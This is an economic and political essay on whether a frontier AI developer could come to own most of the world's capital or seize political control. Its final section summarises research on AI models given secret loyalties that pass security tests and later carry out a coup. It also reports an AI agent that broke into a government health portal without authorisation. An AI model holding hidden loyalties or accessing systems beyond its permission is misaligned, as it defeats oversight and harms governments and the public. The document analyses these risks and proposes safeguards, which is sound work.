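In Davidson's scenario, a company first gains a monopoly on frontier AI. It might automate its research before anyone else and use the resulting lead to buy up most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive work, adjusted for quality. A company could also block diffusion more easily than a country, because it can refuse to make sales that help its rivals.

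Next, the company would need to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before another developer broke its monopoly. It couldn't buy that much in time. At $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, it would need 200 years to buy half of the world's $400 trillion stock. It would instead have to build capital that copies itself, such as robots that make robots.

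Davidson generously supposes that the company has acquired $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months left. If the capital doubled every month, the company would end up with $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion that everyone else has. After eight months, it would have only $256 trillion. But Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI. At that pace, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months, less than half a per cent of what everyone else has.

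Anthropic's spending commitments already come close to the starting sum, so it is less far-fetched than it sounds. But much of that money will pay to use computers that other companies own, and data centres can't build more data centres.

Davidson later revised the calculation in the company's favour. He had started it at AGI because he assumed that once other countries and companies had AGI, their larger stock of machines would give them more production experience and therefore better machines. But a company with much smarter AI might learn more from each robot it built. He now starts the calculation when AI has finished improving its own software on the chips available. By then the company would have much better AI to design robots, and would have had longer to experiment with them.

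In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson suggests that the most plausible version involves a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that double in number every month at first and then faster. If the capital doubled at a steady monthly pace, $250 billion would become $16 trillion in six months, far short of most of the world's capital. If the pace doubled after every three doublings, as one commenter suggested, the company would pass $400 trillion in about four months. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether and how fast the doublings speed up. Davidson concludes that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably would not, and after the revision he would still bet against it.

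### How fast machines could copy themselves

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) provides an independent check on the one-year estimate. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, covers the electricity, ore and machining it needs. If robots did all the work, industry could produce all its own inputs, including its workers. Von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand.

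Binder finds that a fully automated American economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, that output would double every 20 months. Growth would be slower at first, because few of today's machines can run without people. In Binder's model of the transition, total output takes several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation takes about four years.

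These figures are bad for the company in Davidson's scenario. Even if its industry were fully automated from the first day and doubled every year, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.4 trillion in six months. With a three-month lead, which is closer to the gaps between developers today, it would grow to $1.2 trillion.

But Binder assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology, whereas the company in the scenario has superhuman AI redesigning everything, so yearly doubling is closer to a lower limit than a forecast. Kokotajlo puts the chance that superintelligent AI could design and build self-copying nanobots within three months at between 5 and 50 per cent. I would put it near the bottom of that range, because the project needs physical experiments and the first designs may not work.

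The company would also need help from existing firms. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, since it could wait six months and work with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could steal ASML's data, take ASML over or hire away its suppliers. Davidson replied that firms like ASML keep their secrets on computers with no internet connection and in employees' heads, and that replacing ASML would take months. He thinks Kokotajlo has a stronger point about sabotage, since ASML would have no runner-up to wait for if the leader could hold back its rivals for years.

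Governments would have strong reasons to step in long before one company owned most of the world's capital, since a company with that much industry could make weapons. So one company could outgrow the rest of the world only if it simultaneously kept a monopoly, copied machines at an unprecedented speed, and avoided interference.

### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone on the ground. A leader could get further ahead by expanding into space if it claimed more of the solar system than its existing share of the world economy. Davidson points out that a country with 60 per cent of world output might be able to claim only 60 per cent of the solar system, which would leave shares unchanged. It is unclear whether being first would allow it to claim much more.

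Space could still make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country had 90 per cent of world output because its technology was better, and used that lead to claim 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. Other countries would eventually match its technology, but by then the resources would be taken. A company could do the same, but it would first have to outgrow everyone else on Earth.

Even a company or country that outgrew the rest of the world might not be able to rule it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out to Davidson that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet nuclear weapons protect both countries from American domination. A commenter on LessWrong thought this protection would weaken once most American industry was in space, beyond the reach of an attack.

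### Would shares of wealth freeze?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a simple model in which each year's resources are produced from the previous year's, and whoever owns the inputs owns the output. If all owners reinvest everything, the world gets richer but each owner's share stays the same. If some owners spend part of their income, their share shrinks, and the owners who reinvest the largest fraction of their income gradually end up with nearly everything.

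The model fits the past poorly because people have been the most valuable resource, and wealth gives its owner little control over what the next generation will want or do. Machines, land and ideas are easier to own and pass on. Christiano thinks the real world might come much closer to the model if these produced everything and human labour no longer mattered.

Suppose a company owns 1 per cent of the world's capital and reinvests all its income, while everyone else reinvests four-fifths of theirs. If capital earns 10 per cent a year, the company needs about 250 years to own half of the total. If capital earns 100 per cent a year, as it might in an economy that doubles annually, the company needs about 44 years.

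This argument is much weaker for a developer than it first appears. If shares of the world's capital froze when a company held $1 trillion out of $400 trillion, the company would keep only 0.25 per cent. To own most of the world's capital, it would have to acquire most of it before the freeze or save more than everyone else for decades. Christiano does think influence could shift a great deal during the transition itself, perhaps to machines with values of their own.

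Rudolf Laine argues that capital will matter more after AGI for another reason: money will buy talent more easily. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had far more money for most of its history, but SpaceX had better people and beat it decisively. Rich investors often can't recognise the best engineers, or can't persuade them to leave work they love. With AGI, an investor could run as many copies of an excellent AI engineer as they could afford chips for. Newcomers with talent but no money would then lose their main way of overtaking established companies.

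The effect on the developer depends on whether it sells access to its best models. If any company can rent the engineer, Laine's argument implies that the advantage goes to whoever is already rich, such as oil producers, banks and large technology companies. If the developer keeps the engineer for itself, each dollar it has will buy more than anyone else's.

### Capital in place of labour

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, apply similar reasoning to the distribution of income between people. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

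In the past, production needed both capital and labour. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as capital accumulated, the return on it fell and wages rose. Rognlie (2016) made a related criticism of explanations that attribute the recent rise in capital's share of income to capital accumulation. These explanations work only if firms replace workers with machines much more readily than the evidence suggests, and Rognlie found that scarce and expensive housing explained the rise better.

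Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms make this switch. Suppose capital receives 30 per cent of all income, and capital per worker then grows tenfold while technology stays the same. In a standard model, capital's share falls to about 4 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5, and rises to about 58 per cent if it is 2. If capital per worker instead grows a hundredfold, capital's share rises to 81 per cent with an elasticity of 2.

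Advanced AI and robots would raise the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, because capital could do more work without people. Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to the owners of capital eventually, which would make income at least as unequal as wealth is now. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

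After that, the richest would pull further ahead by saving more and by investing in private companies that ordinary savers can't buy into. Such companies hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000. This part of the argument is the most relevant to AI developers, because Trammell and Patel expect young companies built around AI to become especially productive. A poorer family's main asset, by contrast, might be a house in Kansas City, which would contribute nothing to making chips or robots.

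Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that capital's share may rise but denies that it must approach 100 per cent. Unless machines can perfectly replace people in every task, capital's share can reach 100 per cent only if capital accumulates without limit. That happens only if new capital always earns more than the return savers demand, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year after depreciation.

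Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes existing machines obsolete. Suppose a robot earns 30 per cent of its price each year. If it loses 10 per cent of its value annually, the owner makes 20 per cent. If it loses 28 per cent because better robots keep appearing, the owner makes 2 per cent, and savers stop adding to their capital. Albrecht's objection weakens the case for the extreme outcome more than the case for a trend in that direction, and a capital share of 70 per cent would still be a huge change.

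Labour could also keep some income if physical work remains expensive to automate. In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, AGI can do any job given enough computing, and labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing capacity grows. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds the assumption that physical tasks take far more computing than mathematical ones. If computing capacity has a limit, people may keep doing the most demanding physical tasks and earn a lasting share of income. Binder would probably disagree, since he thinks an AI that could do every remote job would already have the skills to control a robot.

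Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, questions two assumptions behind the debate: that humans will go on owning the capital, and that the law will protect property on any scale. If AI systems could own property and invested better than people, they would end up with most of the capital, and their developer might be no better off than any other human investor.

### Owning the AI or owning the machines

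Christiano, Laine, and Trammell and Patel all give reasons why owners of capital in general would do well, including owners of land, power stations and chip factories. Their arguments apply to an AI developer only to the extent that it owns such assets, and owning the best AI model may not be enough.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats AI software separately from physical capital, which includes chips and robots. Neither can produce anything without the other. Once AI can do every essential task, developers can copy it on to all the suitable hardware, so hardware becomes the scarce input. Physical capital's share of income then approaches 100 per cent and AI software's share approaches zero, though software's share may surge for a while first.

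To see how quickly this could happen, suppose physical capital and cognitive work each receive half of all income, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If cognitive work becomes ten times as abundant relative to physical capital, its share of income falls to 9 per cent, and if it becomes a hundred times as abundant, to 1 per cent. Similarly, if a taxi company had a hundred excellent drivers for every car, another car would be worth a lot to it and another driver almost nothing.

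This result assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes, but a monopolist could earn more by restricting access to its software. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) assumes that the owners of AI can keep charging for their intellectual property, and sets the fee at about an eighth of output. In the simulation, foreign owners gradually acquire about 70 per cent of the capital in the country that pays them. If the fee grows to a quarter of output or more, they end up with almost all of that country's capital.

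Wossnig's simulation shows how a developer could turn a lead in software into ownership of everything else, even without robots that double every month. But the simulation assumes the fee, so it doesn't show whether competition would allow it. The owners are also a group, so if five competing developers shared the fee equally, none would own more than about a fifth of the capital.

Among the leading developers, only Google owns a large share of today's AI hardware. If Growiec and colleagues are right, OpenAI and Anthropic would gain less from AGI in the long run than the companies that rent them hardware, unless they used a temporary surge in income to buy their own chips, robots and power stations.

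A company trying to own most of the world's capital would also have to keep changing what it buys, because different kinds of capital would become scarce over time. Chips are scarce now, but in the transition Binder describes, robots and machine tools are scarce at first, and electricity supply takes years to expand. Owners of natural resources receive about 5 per cent of world income today, but Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories eventually cover the world. By then, a company that owned every AI chip might be paying most of its income to landowners.

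## Who receives the value that advanced AI creates?

A common objection to the economic argument is that suppliers, rivals, users and firms that build on a technology share its value, so the company that was first need not become the richest. An AI developer depends on chip suppliers to run its models, other companies to build products on them, and customers who know how to use them. These groups already keep part of the benefit, so landowners would not be the first to claim a share of the developer's income.

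### Complementary assets

The British company EMI is a standard example of an inventor that failed to hold its market. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield did the research behind the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years, and had left the business by the eighth year. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, the economist David Teece uses cases like this to explain when innovators profit and when imitators or suppliers profit instead.

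The share of value an innovator keeps depends heavily on how well it can protect its idea. Coca-Cola sells its drink worldwide while keeping the formula secret, but anyone can copy the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. Patents rarely give full protection, because competitors can often design around them at modest cost.

An innovator can also commit to the wrong design. De Havilland's Comet entered commercial service about six years before Boeing's 707, but it had technical and commercial flaws, and De Havilland had invested too much in producing it to switch designs. Once an industry settles on a design, firms compete mainly on price, which favours those that can manufacture and distribute cheaply.

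Those abilities are examples of complementary assets. Some are generic, such as the machines in a shoe factory, which can make almost any running shoe. Others are specialised, such as the repair shops that Mazda needed for its unusual rotary engine. If an idea is easy to copy and needs specialised assets, the owners of those assets can demand much of the profit. An innovator whose idea is well protected has time to build or buy the assets.

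Frontier models are only partly protected from imitation. Developers keep the parameters of their best models secret, but rivals can train on the models' answers and hire the people who built them. Customers also hold many of the assets needed to profit from these models, such as a bank's licence or a hospital's relationships with its patients.

Chips fit Teece's scheme less well. They are mostly generic, since a data centre can run any developer's models, and Teece expected generic equipment to be easy to find. But advanced chips are scarce, so their suppliers can charge every developer a high price, whichever has the best model.

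Teece later extended the theory to general-purpose technologies in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (2018). These technologies, such as steam power and electricity, are used in many industries, keep improving, and make other inventions easier. Teece wrote that their pioneers can typically extract "only a tiny fraction of the value", because most of the uses are in other people's businesses. He thought AI might eventually join this group. He also thought pioneers could sometimes succeed, and pointed out that Intel invented the microprocessor and still had a leading position more than 30 years later.

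### The share that innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators keep about 2.2 per cent of the total social gain from their innovations.

Nordhaus estimated how much of the gain from better methods innovators keep as profit beyond a normal return on their investment and risk. Better methods lower costs, so profits rise with productivity if innovators keep the gains and prices stay the same, while prices fall along with costs if competition passes the gains on to customers. Using data on American non-farm businesses from 1948 to 2001, he found that innovators keep an estimated 7 per cent or so of the gain at first, and that this share shrinks by around 20 per cent a year.

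Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society forever. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about 75 cents in the eleventh. With a discount rate of 9 per cent, which makes $109 next year worth $100 today, the innovator's profits come to 2.2 per cent of the total value. A lower discount rate makes this share smaller, because the profits come early and the value to society continues.

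The figure is an average for a whole economy, so some innovators kept far more. It may also miss profits that one firm takes from another. If a new company earns $1 billion by driving out an old one that used to earn the same amount, total profit does not change. A developer that took over its customers' industries could become very rich this way.

A developer could become extremely rich by keeping even a small share of the gains from AGI. World output was about $118 trillion in 2025. If AGI doubled it and a single developer kept 2.2 per cent of the increase, the developer would earn $2.6 trillion a year, more than three times Amazon's revenue. At the initial rate of 7 per cent, it would earn about $8 trillion. That would make it by far the largest company in history, though it would receive less than 4 per cent of the doubled world output. Nordhaus's estimate is therefore good evidence against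 a developer owning most of the world, but it gives little reason to doubt that one could become richer than any company today.

### How often pioneers lose their markets

*First-Mover Advantages* (1988), by the business scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, describes three ways a company can gain an advantage by being first. It can stay ahead technically through experience or patents, acquire scarce assets before its rivals do, and win customers who would later find it costly to switch.

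All three advantages exist in AI to some degree. Anthropic's long-term contracts for computing capacity may leave less for competitors, and a company that has built its software around one model has a reason to keep using it. But the pioneer also makes mistakes that followers can avoid, and a new technology may make the pioneer's investments obsolete.

Surveys of surviving firms once suggested that pioneers, the first firms to sell a product, did very well, averaging about 30 per cent of their market. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that these surveys left out pioneers that had failed and counted successful followers as pioneers. In one large database, 52 per cent of firms described themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead identified pioneers from articles and books, many written when each product was new.

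In the 36 product categories with full data, 47 per cent of pioneers had failed, meaning that the brand was no longer sold in that category. The pioneers' average market share was 10 per cent, counting failures as zero, and only 11 per cent still led their markets. In the categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer had led for five years.

Golder and Tellis did not choose the categories at random, but they deliberately included some that favoured pioneers. They chose seven because each had a famous pioneer, and two of those seven pioneers had still failed. Some companies known as pioneers were not the first in their category. For example, 3M sold a copying machine nine years before Xerox did. Teece credits the drinks company Royal Crown with the first diet cola, whereas Golder and Tellis credit Kirsch's No-Cal, which went on sale in 1952.

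Firms that led when a market began to grow quickly did much better. Only 8 per cent of them failed, their average market share was 28 per cent, and more than half were still leaders. These firms entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. IBM, for instance, began selling personal computers in 1981, six years after a small company called MITS.

It is unclear which group the first developer of AGI would belong to. If the first AGI were expensive and unreliable, its developer might end up like MITS. If the market grew as soon as AGI existed, the pioneer and the early leader would be the same company, and early leaders' better record would be more relevant. Followers would also have only months to enter the market instead of 13 years.

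Later research on first movers is mixed. In 1997, Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon reviewed 66 published tests, 54 of which supported an advantage for first movers. But according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip*, they found no such advantage once they excluded studies based on market share and some other questionable methods. A 2003 study by William Boulding and Markus Christen found that, on average, being first reduced long-run profits.

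Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued that pioneers do best when both the market and the technology change slowly. A study of European mobile phone companies supports this, because the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantage in market share and profits when the third generation arrived. AI currently changes very fast, which is bad for its pioneers if Suarez and Lanzolla are right. An intelligence explosion might instead make fast change good for the leader, if the leader also developed each new generation of AI.

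Lieberman concludes that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", though being first helps in some circumstances. These studies mostly concern market share and profit in a single product category. A company could succeed as a first mover in every category studied and still own a tiny part of the world's capital.

### Revenue and profit in 2026

So far the largest profits from AI have gone to a supplier, Nvidia. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion, an operating profit of $77.5 billion (67% of revenue) and a net profit of $65.3 billion.

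Nvidia's data-centre sales in the third quarter of fiscal 2027 were $107.6 billion, of which $60.1 billion came from hyperscale customers, the companies with the largest data centres, and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds and other businesses, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Much of the hyperscale revenue comes from the roughly $700 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend this year. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where people share open-weight models, so it is moving into distributing AI as well as supplying the hardware.

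Anthropic's revenue is growing faster than Nvidia's but is much smaller. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of $11.6 billion, up from $4.7 billion the quarter before. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue then reached $17 billion, but Anthropic returned to an operating loss. In about the same three months, Nvidia's operating profit was more than four times Anthropic's revenue.

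Computing is the main reason. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, or 55 per cent of its revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Much of its future spending will go to Amazon and to two companies that make competing models, Google and SpaceXAI. Williams calculates that Anthropic will need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending commitments.

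Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The loss is about five times the company's revenue for the half-year, yet Anthropic ended June with larger cash reserves than all but two companies outside banking. The loss therefore probably reflects accounting charges more than money spent, and is a poor guide to whether selling Claude is profitable.

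OpenAI was losing far more relative to its sales in the first half of 2025. Press reports put its revenue for that period at $4.3 billion and its operating loss at $7.8 billion. Those figures are too old to show its current finances, but they fit the same pattern of a developer that spends all its revenue on computing and research.

These comparisons exaggerate the suppliers' share of the value that AI creates. Cloud companies use chips for years after buying them, so Nvidia records income now for capacity that developers will sell until about 2030. If demand for AI disappoints, Nvidia's sales will drop and the cloud companies will own chips they cannot rent out. Nvidia also bears risk from its supply commitments, which rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. Developers' losses also include spending on research for future models, which is an investment.

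Firms that build on the models receive a smaller but substantial part of the value. Menlo Ventures' estimates imply that about $55 billion of what businesses spend on AI each year goes to companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies include other model developers as well as firms such as the maker of Cursor. The $55 billion is revenue rather than profit, and some of these companies use part of it to pay for access to the leading developers' models.

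Users may gain more than all of these companies together. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) estimated it by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98. With about 82 million users, this comes to $97 billion for 2024, while the main developers' American revenue was around $7 billion.

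The estimate is rough because people are bad at pricing something they get free. But it would have to be about fourteen times too high for users' gains to be as small as the developers' revenue. It also leaves out businesses' gains and the losses of people whose work AI replaces.

### Dividing 100 dollars

Suppose a law firm uses a research tool that runs on Anthropic's models, and the tool saves it work worth $100. The firm pays $30 for the tool, and the tool's maker passes $20 of this on to Anthropic. At the rate in its accounts for the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends $11 of the $20 on compute and infrastructure. Suppose that all of this goes to a cloud company, which spends half of it on Nvidia's chips. The $100 then divides as follows:

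| Recipient | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Law firm and its clients | $70.00 | Assumed |
| Maker of the research tool, before its other costs | $10.00 | Assumed |
| Anthropic, after paying for compute | $9.00 | Measured share (45%) of an assumed payment |
| Cloud company, after paying for chips | $5.50 | Assumed |
| Nvidia's operating profit | $3.70 | Measured margin (67%) on an assumed payment |
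| Nvidia's suppliers, staff and other costs | $1.80 | Measured remainder of the same payment |

Anthropic still has to pay its staff and other bills out of its $9. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of 3.3 per cent of revenue, which would be about 70 cents on the $20.

The result depends less on the two measured ratios than on the assumption that the law firm pays $30. If there were no other model or tool worth using, Anthropic could sell directly to the firm for $80. The compute would cost $11 if the suppliers did not raise their prices, so Anthropic would have $69 left instead of $9. The law firm would still be $20 better off than without AI.

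Competition therefore explains most of the gap between what AI is worth and what its developers earn. Nvidia's profits are evidence that the supplier with the fewest substitutes has the strongest position. A developer with equally few substitutes might do just as well, or Nvidia and the cloud companies might demand a share of its gains.

### Slow organisational change

Customers also need time to find uses for a new technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the speed at which capabilities improve.

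They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want research into whether computer simulations and better regulation could make testing faster. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

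A short lead is worth less to a developer if customers adopt AGI slowly. Suppose a developer reaches AGI three months before anyone else and its potential customers adopt it at an even rate over five years. Only 5 per cent of them will choose a supplier while the developer has no competitors, and the rest will be able to compare several. If they all adopted it within six months instead, half would choose during those three months.

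Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, the companies that reorganise fastest to use AI will gain the most, and these may be banks or manufacturers that have never trained a model.

Anthropic's sales are some evidence against slow adoption, at least in programming and office work. Its revenue more than tripled in two quarters, which means many customers can change quickly when a tool fits into work they already do. The claim about medicine can still hold, since giving a programmer a new tool is much easier than redesigning a hospital. The overall effect of slow adoption depends on how much of the economy resembles programming and how much resembles medicine.

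Slow customers can also help a leading developer. A company that takes two years to adopt a system may take just as long to replace it, so the 5 per cent who chose early might stay.

### Could AGI supply its own complementary assets?

The strongest reply to the ecosystem objection is that past technologies could not do the work of the firms that bought them. EMI needed other people's skills to persuade hospitals to buy its scanner, to train the doctors who used it, and to repair it, and its competitors had more of those skills. An AGI could write the sales material, train the users, answer support calls and manage the factory.

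If this is right, the historical record is a poor guide. Many of the assets on Teece's list consist largely of skilled labour and know-how, which AGI would provide. A developer also would not have to wait for its customers to reorganise, because it could start new firms designed around AI. Sytsma's model of competing economies makes a similar assumption, but it also assumes that AGI works reliably once deployed, which a developer could not take for granted in the first month.

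Suppose existing car insurers charge $1,000 a year for a policy, and an insurer run by AGI could provide the same policy at a cost of $600. If only one developer has AGI and starts its own insurer, it can charge $990 and make $390 on each policy, while the customer saves $10. The developer then receives nearly all of the value that, according to the ecosystem objection, would go to insurers and their customers.

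If two developers have AGI and both start insurers, they will undercut each other until the price is close to $600. Customers then gain almost $400, and each developer makes a normal return. Both systems can do their own marketing and administration, so these skills are no longer scarce and neither developer can charge extra for them. By Teece's reasoning, the profit will go to the owners of whatever remains hard to obtain, such as chips, or insurance licences if regulators issue few of them.

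The reply therefore shows how a developer could take its customers' share of the value, but not how it could keep it after rivals caught up. It strengthens the case for concentration only if the developer's lead lasts.

Some assets also take time to build, however capable the AI is. A drug company needs trials with human patients, and an insurer needs a licence and enough capital to pay claims. If AGI cut the time it takes to become a large drug maker from ten years to three, a developer with a three-month lead would have several competitors long before it finished. If AGI cut the time to build an accounting program from two years to two months, the same developer could finish within its lead.

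So a developer would probably first take over software and other businesses with few physical or legal requirements. Firms like the maker of the legal research tool are more exposed than the law firm, which has a licence and its clients' trust. Even in software, incumbents hold customers' data and may be able to defend themselves with a rival developer's AI.

Current systems are some way from managing all this alone. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. Running an insurer is more like the open-ended tasks, because nobody can quickly check whether a strategy was right. But Kapoor and colleagues expect rapid progress, which would apply here too, and results from this year's agents don't rule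 out that an AGI could manage alone.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Developers' profit margins would be more informative than their revenue, which could grow rapidly on either view because both sides expect AI to be extremely useful. The ecosystem view would look right if developers' sales grew tenfold while competition held their operating margins near zero. But if one developer kept a margin like Nvidia's for several years, after paying for research and computing, it would be capturing value that competition has so far passed on to others.

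The share of a developer's revenue that goes to suppliers also matters, but it could fall for two reasons. Anthropic might spend less than 55 per cent of its revenue on computing because chips had become cheaper, which would save its rivals money too. Or it might have gained enough bargaining power to get better terms than its rivals, which would favour concentration. Comparing what developers pay for the same chips would help to distinguish these cases.

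The clearest evidence for the reply would come from developers' own businesses outside AI. If a developer started an insurer or an accounting firm, and within a year the new firm took customers from established companies with equally good models, that would suggest AGI can replace complementary assets. If such ventures kept needing partners, as Alphabet's drug business does now, the assets would still have some value. If a developer bought an established insurer, the evidence would be ambiguous, but the price would indicate how much the developer valued the licence, data and customers.

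Yearly estimates of consumer surplus, made with the same method each time, would provide another test. If competition is working, users' gains should grow at least as fast as developers' profits. Users' gains could also grow under a monopoly, since the insurer's customers gain $10 even with only one seller, so the size of those gains relative to profits matters more than their total.

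## Could a company turn economic strength into political control?

A developer that kept a profit margin like Nvidia's for years would be extremely rich, but it would still have to obey the law. The last step in the economic argument holds only if the developer turns its money into power over the people who make and enforce the law. The LessWrong essay *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. People often convert one kind into another, as when a businessman supports a politician. But the four are surprisingly independent. For example, a powerful FBI official may have no way of becoming rich or famous.

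At least one company, the British East India Company, has governed a large population. It gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, had its own army, and ruled much of India for most of the following century. It was much weaker in Britain, where it needed a government loan in 1773. Parliament took more control over it that year and again in 1784, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858. An AI developer might similarly dominate small countries that relied on it, long before it could resist the government of the country where it had its offices and data centres.

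### Replacing people who could refuse

Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can delay an order until it no longer matters. A plot also becomes harder to hide as more people join. If it needs 50 people, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 8 per cent. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed five people, the chance that nobody reported it would be about 77 per cent.

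Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine what could happen if AI surpassed the best human experts in skills that are critical for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. They identify three risk factors:

- AI workers could be loyal to one leader instead of to the law or the institution they work for.
- AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
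- A few people could have exclusive access to the capabilities most useful in a coup.

Loyal AI workers would help a head of state seize power more than they would help a company's leader, because a president whose robot soldiers obeyed only the president would control an army. A chief executive who replaced every engineer with loyal AI would still control only a company, but would have removed the people most likely to notice a plot and expose it.

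A company's leader could gain control of another party's army through AI models that are secretly loyal to that leader. Davidson and colleagues think that leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of this. A chief executive could tell a loyal AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive, and each generation could do the same to the next. The company would then sell its models to the armed forces. Military robots running on these models could pass their security tests, work normally at first, and later carry out a coup.

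This plan would work only if the company's remaining staff missed what was happening, the government bought critical systems from this developer, and its testers overlooked the hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their models for secret loyalties, and that governments buy critical systems from several independent providers so that a plotter at one company would control only some of the robots.

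Exclusive access depends on the size of the developer's lead. If Cotra is right that a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in capability, the leaders of one company might briefly have better strategic advice and cyberweapons than any government. They would have to use these advantages before a rival or the state caught up, which would leave little time to persuade hesitant colleagues.

### Dependence and influence

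A company could also gain political power slowly and legally. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* reports a warning that Western governments increasingly depend on private AI firms for strategic and security capabilities.

Suppose a country's police use one developer's models to answer emergency calls, search records and plan patrols. The developer has little leverage if another supplier could take over within a week. But if switching would take two years, legislators considering a tax on AI profits would have to worry about how the developer might respond, even if it never threatened them.

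Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that, besides open seizures of power, she expects wealth and the public's ability to understand events to matter. Like Rudolf Laine, she thinks money will buy far more work once AI can do it, so wealth would bring more influence than it does now. In one of her scenarios, elections continue, but the parties choose their candidates with the help of large technology companies' AI systems, which are biased towards candidates who approve of the companies. Voters accept this because they are getting richer, while a small group decides on foreign policy and investment. Hadshar would expect only moderate concentration if AI never improved beyond its current level.

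Her scenario is most plausible if the companies want the same things. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree publicly about how strictly governments should regulate AI, so each would oppose some of what the other lobbied for. Their interests would align much more closely if Congress proposed a special tax on AI companies.

Persuasive AI would also give one company much less power if its opponents had it too. The essay on Mann's four kinds of power cites a UK government study that found AI models were more persuasive in ordinary chats than expert human canvassers. If both sides in an election could rent similar models, their efforts would partly cancel out, as rival advertisements do.

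Lack of information may be a greater obstacle to resisting a company. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Researchers at the independent laboratory Transluce discovered that OpenAI's agents had also accessed websites of two US government bodies, which OpenAI had failed to notice. These were security failures, not attempts to gain power, but they suggest that a government might learn late about important events inside a developer.

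### The probabilities in Forethought's newsletter

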